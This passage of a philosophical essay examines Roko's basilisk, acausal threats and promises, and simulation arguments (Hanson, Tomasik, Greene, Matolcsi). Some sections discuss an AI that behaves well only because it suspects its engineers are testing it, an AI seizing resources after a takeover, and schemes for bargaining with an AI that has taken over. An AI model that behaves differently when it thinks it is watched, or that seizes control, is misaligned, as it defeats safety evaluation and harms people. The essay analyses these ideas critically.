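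It is also easier to refuse an imagined blackmailer than a real one. Schwarz thought it would be insane to let a blackmailer ruin you when you could pay him one dollar, and he has a point if the blackmailer has already made his demand. The diarist has received no demand and has only worked out what an AI that doesn't exist might want to threaten.

Refusal removes the AI's motive only as far as the AI expects people to refuse, and frightened people may well give in. But very few seem to have done so. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, thinks that people are too lazy for such threats to work, and that the basilisk hasn't changed how much anyone invests in creating beneficial AI.

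### An AI that suspects a test

The post suggests a motive for punishment that doesn't involve influencing the past. An AI might suspect that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation will punish it for being lenient. Punishing people would then be the prudent choice even under CDT.

Suspecting that they are simulated can change what rational agents do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) analyses a game in which each of two players can gain by betraying the other. Before choosing, they watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated players may watch a simulation of their own, and so on, with chance determining whether there is another level. No player can tell whether they are real. A player benefits from betrayal only if they are real, and any given player is very probably simulated, so it can be rational for both to cooperate.

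But those players know the rules of their game, whereas the AI of 2100 would have to guess what its simulators wanted. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that an AI that believed it was in a simulation would have a reason to cooperate with its simulators' apparent goals, since they could turn it off. The most obvious simulators are engineers checking whether the AI is safe to release, and they would be very unlikely to approve one that tortured simulated diarists.

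The same paper points out that an AI with insatiable goals might ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, because it could achieve so much more if its world were real. Such an AI might therefore seize resources despite a possible test. But this gives it no reason to punish anyone, because under CDT punishment achieves nothing even in the real world. So even a slight suspicion that it was being tested for kindness would count against punishment, unless the AI thought a test for cruelty was at least as likely.

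Another commenter under the post imagines a long chain of AIs, each of which punishes people because it fears that a later AI will punish it for not doing so. The last AI has no later AI to fear, so it has no reason to punish. If the AI before it realises this, it has no reason to punish either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first AI. The fear might persist if no AI could tell whether it was the last, but a chain of AIs that punished cruelty could persist in the same way.

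People could try to start such a chain themselves. Another commenter credits Rolf Nelson with the idea of promising now to simulate future AIs and punish any that misbehave, in this case by torturing simulated people. The post's author replies that this would mean creating minds in order to punish them, which is rather similar to what the basilisk does.

The post's main argument, which concerns human beings, supposes that most minds in the universe are simulations created out of fear. Their makers had asked whether they should create observers who ask the same question and suffer if they answer no. The makers answered yes, in case they were such observers themselves. If only one real person in 10,000 asks this question, while practically everyone in the simulations does, then asking it multiplies the odds of being simulated by about 10,000.

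However, the effect of this evidence depends on how likely the story was to begin with. Someone who gave it one chance in a billion should now give it about one in 100,000. The story also requires that real people filled the universe with suffering minds because they mistakenly feared that they were simulated. The post's author also came to doubt the argument, because exactly one observer is "me" whether or not the story is true.

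### Pascal's wager and opposed AIs

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists, because people lose little by believing mistakenly but face eternal damnation if they wrongly disbelieve. People often describe the basilisk as the same wager with an AI in place of God. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the two in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, and *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, published in The Conversation, notes that both assume a vengeful power.

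A later puzzle, Pascal's mugging, replaces Pascal's infinite stakes with very large finite ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. Somebody claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. The AI might give in even if it thought there was only one chance in 10¹² that the threat was real.

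The comparison with Pascal's wager overlooks that the basilisk, unlike Pascal's God, punishes people in order to have existed sooner. Its motive therefore depends on whether its policy influences people's choices. The comparison also suggests that someone used the basilisk to win converts, but *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that articles describing it as an argument for donating never name anyone who used it that way.

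The standard objection to Pascal also applies to the basilisk. A different god might punish exactly the people who believed in Pascal's, and a different AI might punish exactly the people who helped the first. Let *p* be the probability that an AI punishes you if you don't help, *q* the probability that one punishes you if you do, *L* the harm of being punished, and *d* the cost of helping. Helping is worthwhile only if

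(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *d*.

It is easy to imagine AIs that would punish the helpers. Two rival AIs might each punish the people who had helped the other. An AI that hated extortion might punish anyone who gave in to it, so that extortion would never work. One AI might want the diarist to publish the diaries to help it reconstruct people, while another might punish the diarist for publishing friends' secrets.

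The forum user who fears the basilisk denies that *p* and *q* cancel out. On this view, an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to, and the usual version of the threat is the best known. The basilisk is also less far-fetched than the stranger who controls the universe, because it would come from our own planet, perhaps within decades.

It's true that people don't know enough to say that *p* and *q* are equal, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were. But an AI's wish to exist shows only that it would welcome help, not that it would punish people for withholding it. Its rivals would want to exist too, and helping one of them may make the others less likely to exist.

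Guesses about the probabilities differ enormously. Mijic later mentioned figures of around one in 500. The worried forum user thought that giving in would almost certainly change the probability of something terrible by more than one in 1,000. Another participant put the chance at about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. This participant listed five things that all had to happen:

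- Enough information about the person's brain survives to rebuild them.
- The AI finds the person worth simulating.
- It would rather punish the person than use the simulation for something else.
- It is willing to punish someone who can no longer affect anything.
- No other AI stops it.

If each of the five had a one in 100 chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be one in ten billion. If helping means losing 100 units and being punished is as bad as losing a million, helping is worthwhile when the chance of punishment for someone who doesn't help (*p*) exceeds the chance for someone who does (*q*) by more than one in 10,000. The guesses fall on both sides of that threshold, and none is based on measurements.

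Imagining a worse punishment would lower the threshold, but it makes the argument less convincing because anyone can do it. A person who gives in whenever the stakes are high enough will obey whoever makes up the most extreme threat. The paper about the paperclip AI suggests that an AI might change its own goals to make itself immune to such threats. People can do something similar by refusing to act on a threat they have no reason to believe, however severe it is.

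Advanced AIs might also share a norm against extortion, since it tends to leave everyone worse off. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch draws on some theorems about trade between agents that can't communicate, and concludes that claims of powerful dangers from merely knowing about such trade don't stand up to clear reasoning. The worried forum user suspects that the norm would protect only AIs, much as people who oppose torture may still eat animals that can't argue their case. That is a reasonable worry about how AIs might treat us in general, but a norm that left us out wouldn't give them a motive to punish anyone for the past.

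### Promises

Promises have the same problem as threats. Suppose people believe that a future AI will give a wonderful life to a copy of each person who helped build it. Once they have helped, an AI that follows CDT gains nothing by rewarding them, just as the traveller rescued from the desert gains nothing by paying the driver on arrival. If people can't tell what the AI's real policy is, an AI that never rewards anyone benefits as much from their hopes as one that does.

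Some AIs might reward past people because they care about them. The diarist might then expect a copy to have a wonderful life but have no extra reason to publish, because the incentive is the difference between what the copy gets if the diarist publishes and what it gets if the diarist burns the diaries. If a kind AI gives the copy a life worth 1,000 in both cases, the difference is zero. To create an incentive, the AI would have to deny a good life to some of the people it cares about, for the sake of choices they had already made.

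An AI designed to value repaying people who had helped, however, would reward them for its own reasons. Its rewards would depend on what people had done, and it could follow CDT and still keep its promises. A commenter under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* had separately met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made AI more likely. Their hope isn't absurd, since the makers of an AI might want it to be grateful. But it depends on what the makers decide, and two people's hopes are hardly evidence of that.

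The AI in the diarist's case makes both a promise and a threat, so a diarist who welcomes promises but refuses to give in to threats has to tell them apart. One way is to ask what the AI would do if it had no interest in influencing anyone. If it would make no copy, then offering the copy a good life is a promise and saying it will have a bad life is a threat.

With the earlier figures and a 1% chance that the AI makes a copy, publishing is worth 10. Burning is worth 5 if the diarist takes the threat into account and 15 if the diarist ignores it, so a diarist who ignores the threat burns the diaries. If the AI would give every copy a good life without the threat, burning is worth 15 + 10 = 25 to this diarist, who then has even more reason to burn them.

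## What the chance of being simulated would change in practice

A diarist who ignores the AI of 2100 might still be in a simulation that somebody runs for another reason. Several writers have asked how that chance should change what people do. Their answers range from being more entertaining to avoiding certain physics experiments.

### Living for an audience

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should base decisions on the average outcome across the worlds they might be in, weighted by how likely each world is. Suppose that saving for retirement means giving up 10 units of happiness now to gain 15 later. If there is a 20% chance that you live in a simulation that will end before you retire, the expected gain is 0.8 × 15 = 12, which is more than the 10 you give up, so saving is still better. If the chance is 40%, the expected gain is only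 9, so spending the money now is better.

Hanson expects most simulations to be short because detailed ones take a lot of computing power. He imagines a future person who wants to attend a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation contains the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the visitor gets bored and goes for a walk, the program may erase the guests and fill the street with new people. A simulated guest who wanted to live longer should therefore make sure everyone has a good time. The guest would have no reason to give money to the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation doesn't include them.

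Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks the likely kinds of simulation push people's decisions in roughly the same direction. Other things being equal, he advises people to live more for today and care less about distant strangers, who may be crude programs like film extras. He also suggests trying to take part in important events and being dramatic, so that the simulators keep watching, and keeping famous people happy, since a simulator may be playing one of them.

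All this advice relies on ordinary causation. The simulators see what you do and then decide whether to keep you, so a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could accept the advice. But it is hard to know what the simulators want. Hanson guesses from the simulations people make now that perhaps most future simulations of history will be for stories and entertainment. In an email that Hanson answered in March 2001, Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that everything depended on the simulators' motives. In another exchange with Hanson, Robert Bradbury suggested that simulators might want to know how civilisations survive the arrival of very advanced technology. They would then have to keep each simulation running at least until that technology arrived, which would give its inhabitants more reason to save for the future.

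This advice would give the diarist little help, because burning the diaries and publishing a scandal might both entertain the simulators. Hanson adds that simulators may like to play a moral God, and if so, they might reward the diarist for protecting friends' secrets. If they wanted an exact replay of history, nothing the diarist did would make the simulation last longer.

### Helping now or helping the far future

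The chance of living in a short simulation might also affect how people should try to help others. Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, think that influencing the far future matters vastly more than helping anyone alive today, because so many more beings may live then. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that this view underrates near-term help. People in a simulation that ends within a few decades can still help one another, but they have no far future to improve.

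Suppose, for example, that helping people now does 1 unit of good. The far future contains a million times as much life, but an attempt to help it is a thousand times less likely to succeed, so the attempt does an expected 1,000 units of good on a real Earth and none on a simulated one. If you are equally likely to be on any of the Earths, the values are as follows.

| Simulated Earths for each real one | Chance that yours is real | Value of helping now | Value of helping the far future |
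|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 | 250 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 |

This version needs only CDT and uncertainty about which person you are. Tomasik prefers a second version, in which you choose for all your copies at once. With 999 simulated Earths and one real one, helping now does good on all 1,000, for a total of 1,000. Helping the far future works only on the real Earth, where it is also worth 1,000. The options are again equal, as in the third row of the table.

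The versions give different answers if you aren't sure that the simulations exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 999 simulated Earths and a 50% chance of none. Someone who considers only their own position, and is a halfer about Sleeping Beauty, values helping the far future at 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5, compared with 1 for helping now. Someone who chooses for all copies values helping the far future at 1,000 in either case, and helping now at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5. Helping the far future is therefore about 500 times as important as helping now on the first view, but only about twice as important on the second, or for a thirder who considers only their own position. So whether a small chance of being simulated matters a great deal or hardly at all can depend on a dispute that philosophers haven't settled.

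One might expect the far future to win anyway if it is big enough. But a bigger future could also run more simulations. Let *N* be the amount of conscious life in the far future and *E* the amount on Earth in the near term. If a share *F* of the far future's conscious life is in short simulations of planets like ours, there are *F* × *N*/*E* simulated Earths for each real one. Let *D* be the discount for how much harder it is to help the far future, and *T* the extra importance of a typical experience there, which may be more intense. The value of helping the far future, divided by the value of helping now, is then

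*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

When *N* is enormous, *E*/*N* almost vanishes and the ratio is close to *T* × *D*/*F*, however much larger the future gets.

Tomasik suggests 10⁻³ for *D*, partly because later generations may undo whatever we achieve. He suggests 10⁴ for *T*, in case a tiny part of the future contains extremely intense experiences, and 10⁻⁶ for *F*. These values make the far future ten million times as important as the near term. If *E*/*N* is 10⁻³⁰, the far future would be 10³¹ times as important without any simulations.

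With these values of *T* and *D*, helping now could never be the better choice, because *F* can't exceed 1 and the ratio can't fall much below 10. It would be the better choice if future experiences were no more intense than ours and more than a thousandth of future life was in such simulations. Tomasik accepts that other inputs could reverse the result, and nobody has good evidence for any of them.

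The argument also requires the people around you to have experiences. In Hanson's example of a party, there are no Ethiopians to help, and a simulation of one person's life may contain nobody else. Tomasik therefore counts only simulations in which most of the people and animals are simulated in some detail. He also worries about efforts to reduce the suffering of wild animals, his main concern. If people reduced the number of insects in a simulation, it would need less computing power, and the simulators might use the freed computing power to run more simulations full of insects.

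### Building a heaven in the hope of being in one

*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* (2015), a LessWrong post by a user called crmflynn, proposes that humanity should build simulations with a happy afterlife. The simulated people would be new individuals, not copies of anyone. They would live in a world like ours without knowing it was simulated, and after death they would move to a pleasant place where they could meet the people they had lost. If our civilisation did this, it would be evidence that other civilisations like ours do it too, and that we may be living in one of their simulations.

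Calvin is in the title because Calvinists believe that God has already decided whom to save. Living a devout life can't change that decision, but a devout person may take their devotion as a sign that God chose to save them. Building a heaven would likewise be a good sign, both for the builders and for relatives who had already died.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it can be rational to build simulations that include an afterlife. Suppose a ruler decides for all humanity and values an afterlife at 10,000 units. The ruler's credence in being in such a simulation will be 2% if humanity builds them and 1% if it doesn't. The ruler loses 50 units by building them. Under EDT, building is worth 0.02 × 10,000 − 50 = 150 units and not building is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units, so the ruler should build.

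Under CDT, the ruler uses the same probability *p* for both options, because nothing humanity builds can affect whether somebody else has already built our world. Building is worth 10,000*p* − 50 and not building is worth 10,000*p*, so the ruler should save the 50 units whatever *p* is. The ruler might still build the simulations out of kindness to the people in them. The post also gives this reason, and it doesn't depend on whether we are simulated.

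Even under EDT, most people have much less to gain than the ruler. If a donation raises the chance that humanity will build the simulations by one in a million, that increase alone raises the donor's credence in an afterlife by one in a hundred million. With the same figures, that is worth 0.0001 units. The donation is worth more if it is also evidence that many similar people will donate.

In the comments, a user named Lumifer called the idea magical thinking, because what people believe doesn't change reality. Another user, gjm, correctly replied that what our society decides can still be evidence about what similar societies tend to do. But gjm thought this evidence would be very weak and would justify at most a tiny increase in anyone's credence in an afterlife. There are many other reasons to doubt that advanced civilisations would make such simulations, including that they might prefer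 to create people in a better world from the start.

A third user, V_V, compared the proposal to cooperating with another player in the hope that they will reason as you do. That hope is reasonable when the other player is your exact copy. But anyone simulating us would probably have a different history and far more knowledge, so we have little reason to expect them to decide as we do.

In the fuller text of *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, another commenter pointed out that if many people want to build heavens, some will want to build hells. The author answered that this was a reason to build more heavens, just as adding white marbles to an urn reduces the chance of drawing a black one. Under CDT, however, adding marbles can't change the colour of one drawn long ago.

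If people in these simulations live for 80 years and then spend 8,000 in heaven, only about 1% of their time comes before death. One commenter thought that if such simulations were common, we should expect to be in heaven already. On that reasoning, the fact that we aren't is some evidence that they are not common.

Someone else suggested a more modest use for simulations. A person who expects to lose their job tomorrow could create millions of simulations of themselves, starting from today, in which some unlikely event saves the job. They could then expect to be one of the copies who keep the job. Even if they are right to expect this, the original person still loses the job and has to pay for the simulations.

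### The danger of finding out

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene uses the same kind of evidence to argue that we should not build ancestor simulations. If simulated people run simulations of their own, the computer running the first simulation has to run all the others too, and the computing power needed could grow without limit. Programmers usually stop a program that behaves like this. Bostrom suggested in a 2001 email that simulators would often end simulations that came to need a lot of computing power.

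Greene's example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate her own past life millions of times, with different chance events. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use it. Margaret would love to see the results, but she may be in one of the runs herself. Say that using the program is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and that not using it is worth 0. If *p* is her credence that using it would end her world, using it is worth

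(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*.

Under EDT, she should not use the program. If she uses it, the original Margaret, who has the same reasons, probably used it too. Nearly all Margarets are then simulated, so *p* is close to 1 and using the program is worth almost −1.

CDT may not give Margaret a stable answer. As she becomes more confident that she will use the program, *p* rises and using it looks like a mistake. As she becomes more confident that she won't, *p* falls and using it looks safe again. Some causal decision theorists accept that CDT recommends neither option in such cases. Greene thinks Margaret should decide not to use the program and conclude from her caution that she is probably not simulated. He draws the same tentative conclusion for humanity.

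Greene and crmflynn agree that building simulations would be evidence that we are in one. They disagree about whether that would be good news, because crmflynn expects a happy afterlife and Greene fears that the simulators will switch us off.

Greene also warns against experiments that test whether we live in a simulation. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage described how a simulation that divided space into a grid might leave traces in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares looking for such traces to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If physicists found them, the simulators might end the simulation, while finding none would teach physicists very little, since a better simulation would leave no traces.

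This argument is purely causal, because the discovery would affect what the simulators did next. It can also apply when the probabilities are small. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that an experiment will reveal that we are simulated, and one in 100 that the simulators will then end our world. The risk that the experiment leads to the end of our world is then one in 100,000. Greene thinks that if a particle collider carried a risk like that, its expected benefits would have to be extraordinary for the work to continue.

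The weak premise is that the simulators would end the simulation if the people in it found out what they were. Greene supposes the simulators may be studying how history would have gone if, for example, the events before the First World War had been different. The discovery would change how the simulated people behaved and spoil the results. But the simulators might have all the data they need by then, or might want to know how people react to the discovery. They might also be running the simulation for fun, although Greene thinks research is at least as likely.

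The simulators could also hide the evidence, for example by faking a few readings from a cosmic-ray detector. Greene objects that changing a simulation could make it useless for research, but his examples are much larger changes, such as altering the laws of physics or removing people's desire to build simulations. Faking a few readings would disturb the simulated history less than ending the simulation would.

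Avoiding the experiment may be risky too. If the real physicists looked for traces and found none, a simulated history in which they were too frightened to look would be less accurate. Hanson similarly suggested that if many people in real history thought they were simulated, having too few people in a simulation think so might be a problem. Mark Walker replied to Hanson that this again depends on the experimenters. If they wanted to study unsuspecting people, we should behave as though we weren't simulated.

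Greene denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager, because it uses finite stakes and a specific hypothesis. That avoids the problems with infinity, but people still have to compare the chance that simulators would punish a discovery with the chance that they would reward it. Greene mentions a possible reward and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has seriously used it to defend the experiments. He wants people to think more before running them, but it's hard to see how that could reveal anything about the simulators' plans.

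### Promising to reward an AI

In the last proposal, humans run the simulations and an AI cannot be sure whether it is in one. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) considers what might persuade an AI that has taken over the world not to kill everyone. He proposes that if humanity instead builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through the universe, humanity should spend a small part of its wealth simulating civilisations that are about to build powerful AI.

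The simulators would watch what each AI did after it took over. They would give an AI ten planets in the real universe if it left people free on Earth and changed its code so that it could never harm them. It would have to do this before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that harmed people or started testing its surroundings could expect at most a computer to run on. Matolcsi opposes torturing AIs that refuse, partly because he thinks it would be wrong and partly because a smart AI might not give in to threats.

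Suppose the AI wants to turn as many planets as possible into paperclips, and let *s* be its credence that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if it is real and gains it ten if it is simulated. It should spare the Earth if

*s* × 10 > (1 − *s*) × 1,

which is true when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The real cost could be much higher, because an AI that can't turn the whole Earth into factories may start colonising space later. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the universe it could reach, and he would increase the reward to cover this.

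An AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) could accept the offer, because if it is simulated, sparing people causes the simulators to reward it. Its choice doesn't have to affect the past. The AI does have to care about planets outside its own world, as a paperclip maximiser would.

The diarist has no message from the AI of 2100 and can't find out what it would do. By contrast, Matolcsi published his promise in 2024, so an AI that takes over later can read it before choosing what to do. The promise would influence the AI as any other text might, by changing its beliefs. If humans in more fortunate worlds later broke the promise, that would not change what an AI in our world had already done. But the promise will sway the AI only if the AI expects those humans to keep it, so the problem of follow-through remains.

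Some commenters doubted that anyone could make such a promise binding. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all their future money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that he was asking for a much smaller sacrifice, and that a rich adult might well honour a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. He admitted that he wanted to commit himself now because he might no longer feel like giving up ten planets once he and his friends were safe.

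Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares, who had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that clever reasoning about simulations would not save humanity. They agree that humans can't build a convincing enough simulation with present technology, and that nobody can get half the universe from an AI by offering less than half in return. Matolcsi proposes leaving the simulations to a much more advanced civilisation and asking the AI for only one planet.

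Soares also saw no particular reason for an AI to think that its simulators would reward it for being nice to humans. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have an obvious interest in simulating this period, and that his own post is evidence of what some of them would want. That may make the AI think such a reward is more likely, but how much more depends on how many other kinds of simulators might exist. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might find so many possibilities that it would ignore them all.

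In the comments under his post, Soares raised another objection, about humanity's chance of avoiding a takeover. If that required winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the chance would be about one in 4 × 10²². The few worlds in which humans survived could then barely obtain a single star for the others, even by offering everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe the chance is that low. He adds that the AI should consider how often civilisations broadly like ours succeed, as well as what could still happen from our present position.

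Soares also thought the survivors would not know what to offer, because one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This is a weaker objection to Matolcsi's plan, since the simulators could study each AI to find out what it wanted. Finally, Soares thought the survivors might prefer to keep the planets for themselves. Matolcsi expects that at least a few people would give some up, and says he intends to be one of them.

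Another commenter noted that an AI that had won could also simulate many young AIs like its former self, so that a young AI would no longer expect its simulators to be human. If humans win only rarely, the AIs that win have far more resources than humans for running these simulations. The commenter concluded that humans could bargain only for a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning, which might keep humanity alive for a billion years or only one year.

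Matolcsi notes that his argument also suggests that we may be in such a simulation. But each of us knows that we are conscious, which is some evidence against this that the AI lacks, since he would prefer to fill the simulations with actors or with figures that have no inner life. If we are in one anyway, the simulators are testing the AI, and it isn't clear that they expect anything from us. He tentatively concludes that people should keep behaving as if the world were real, though perhaps they should be especially kind to young AIs.
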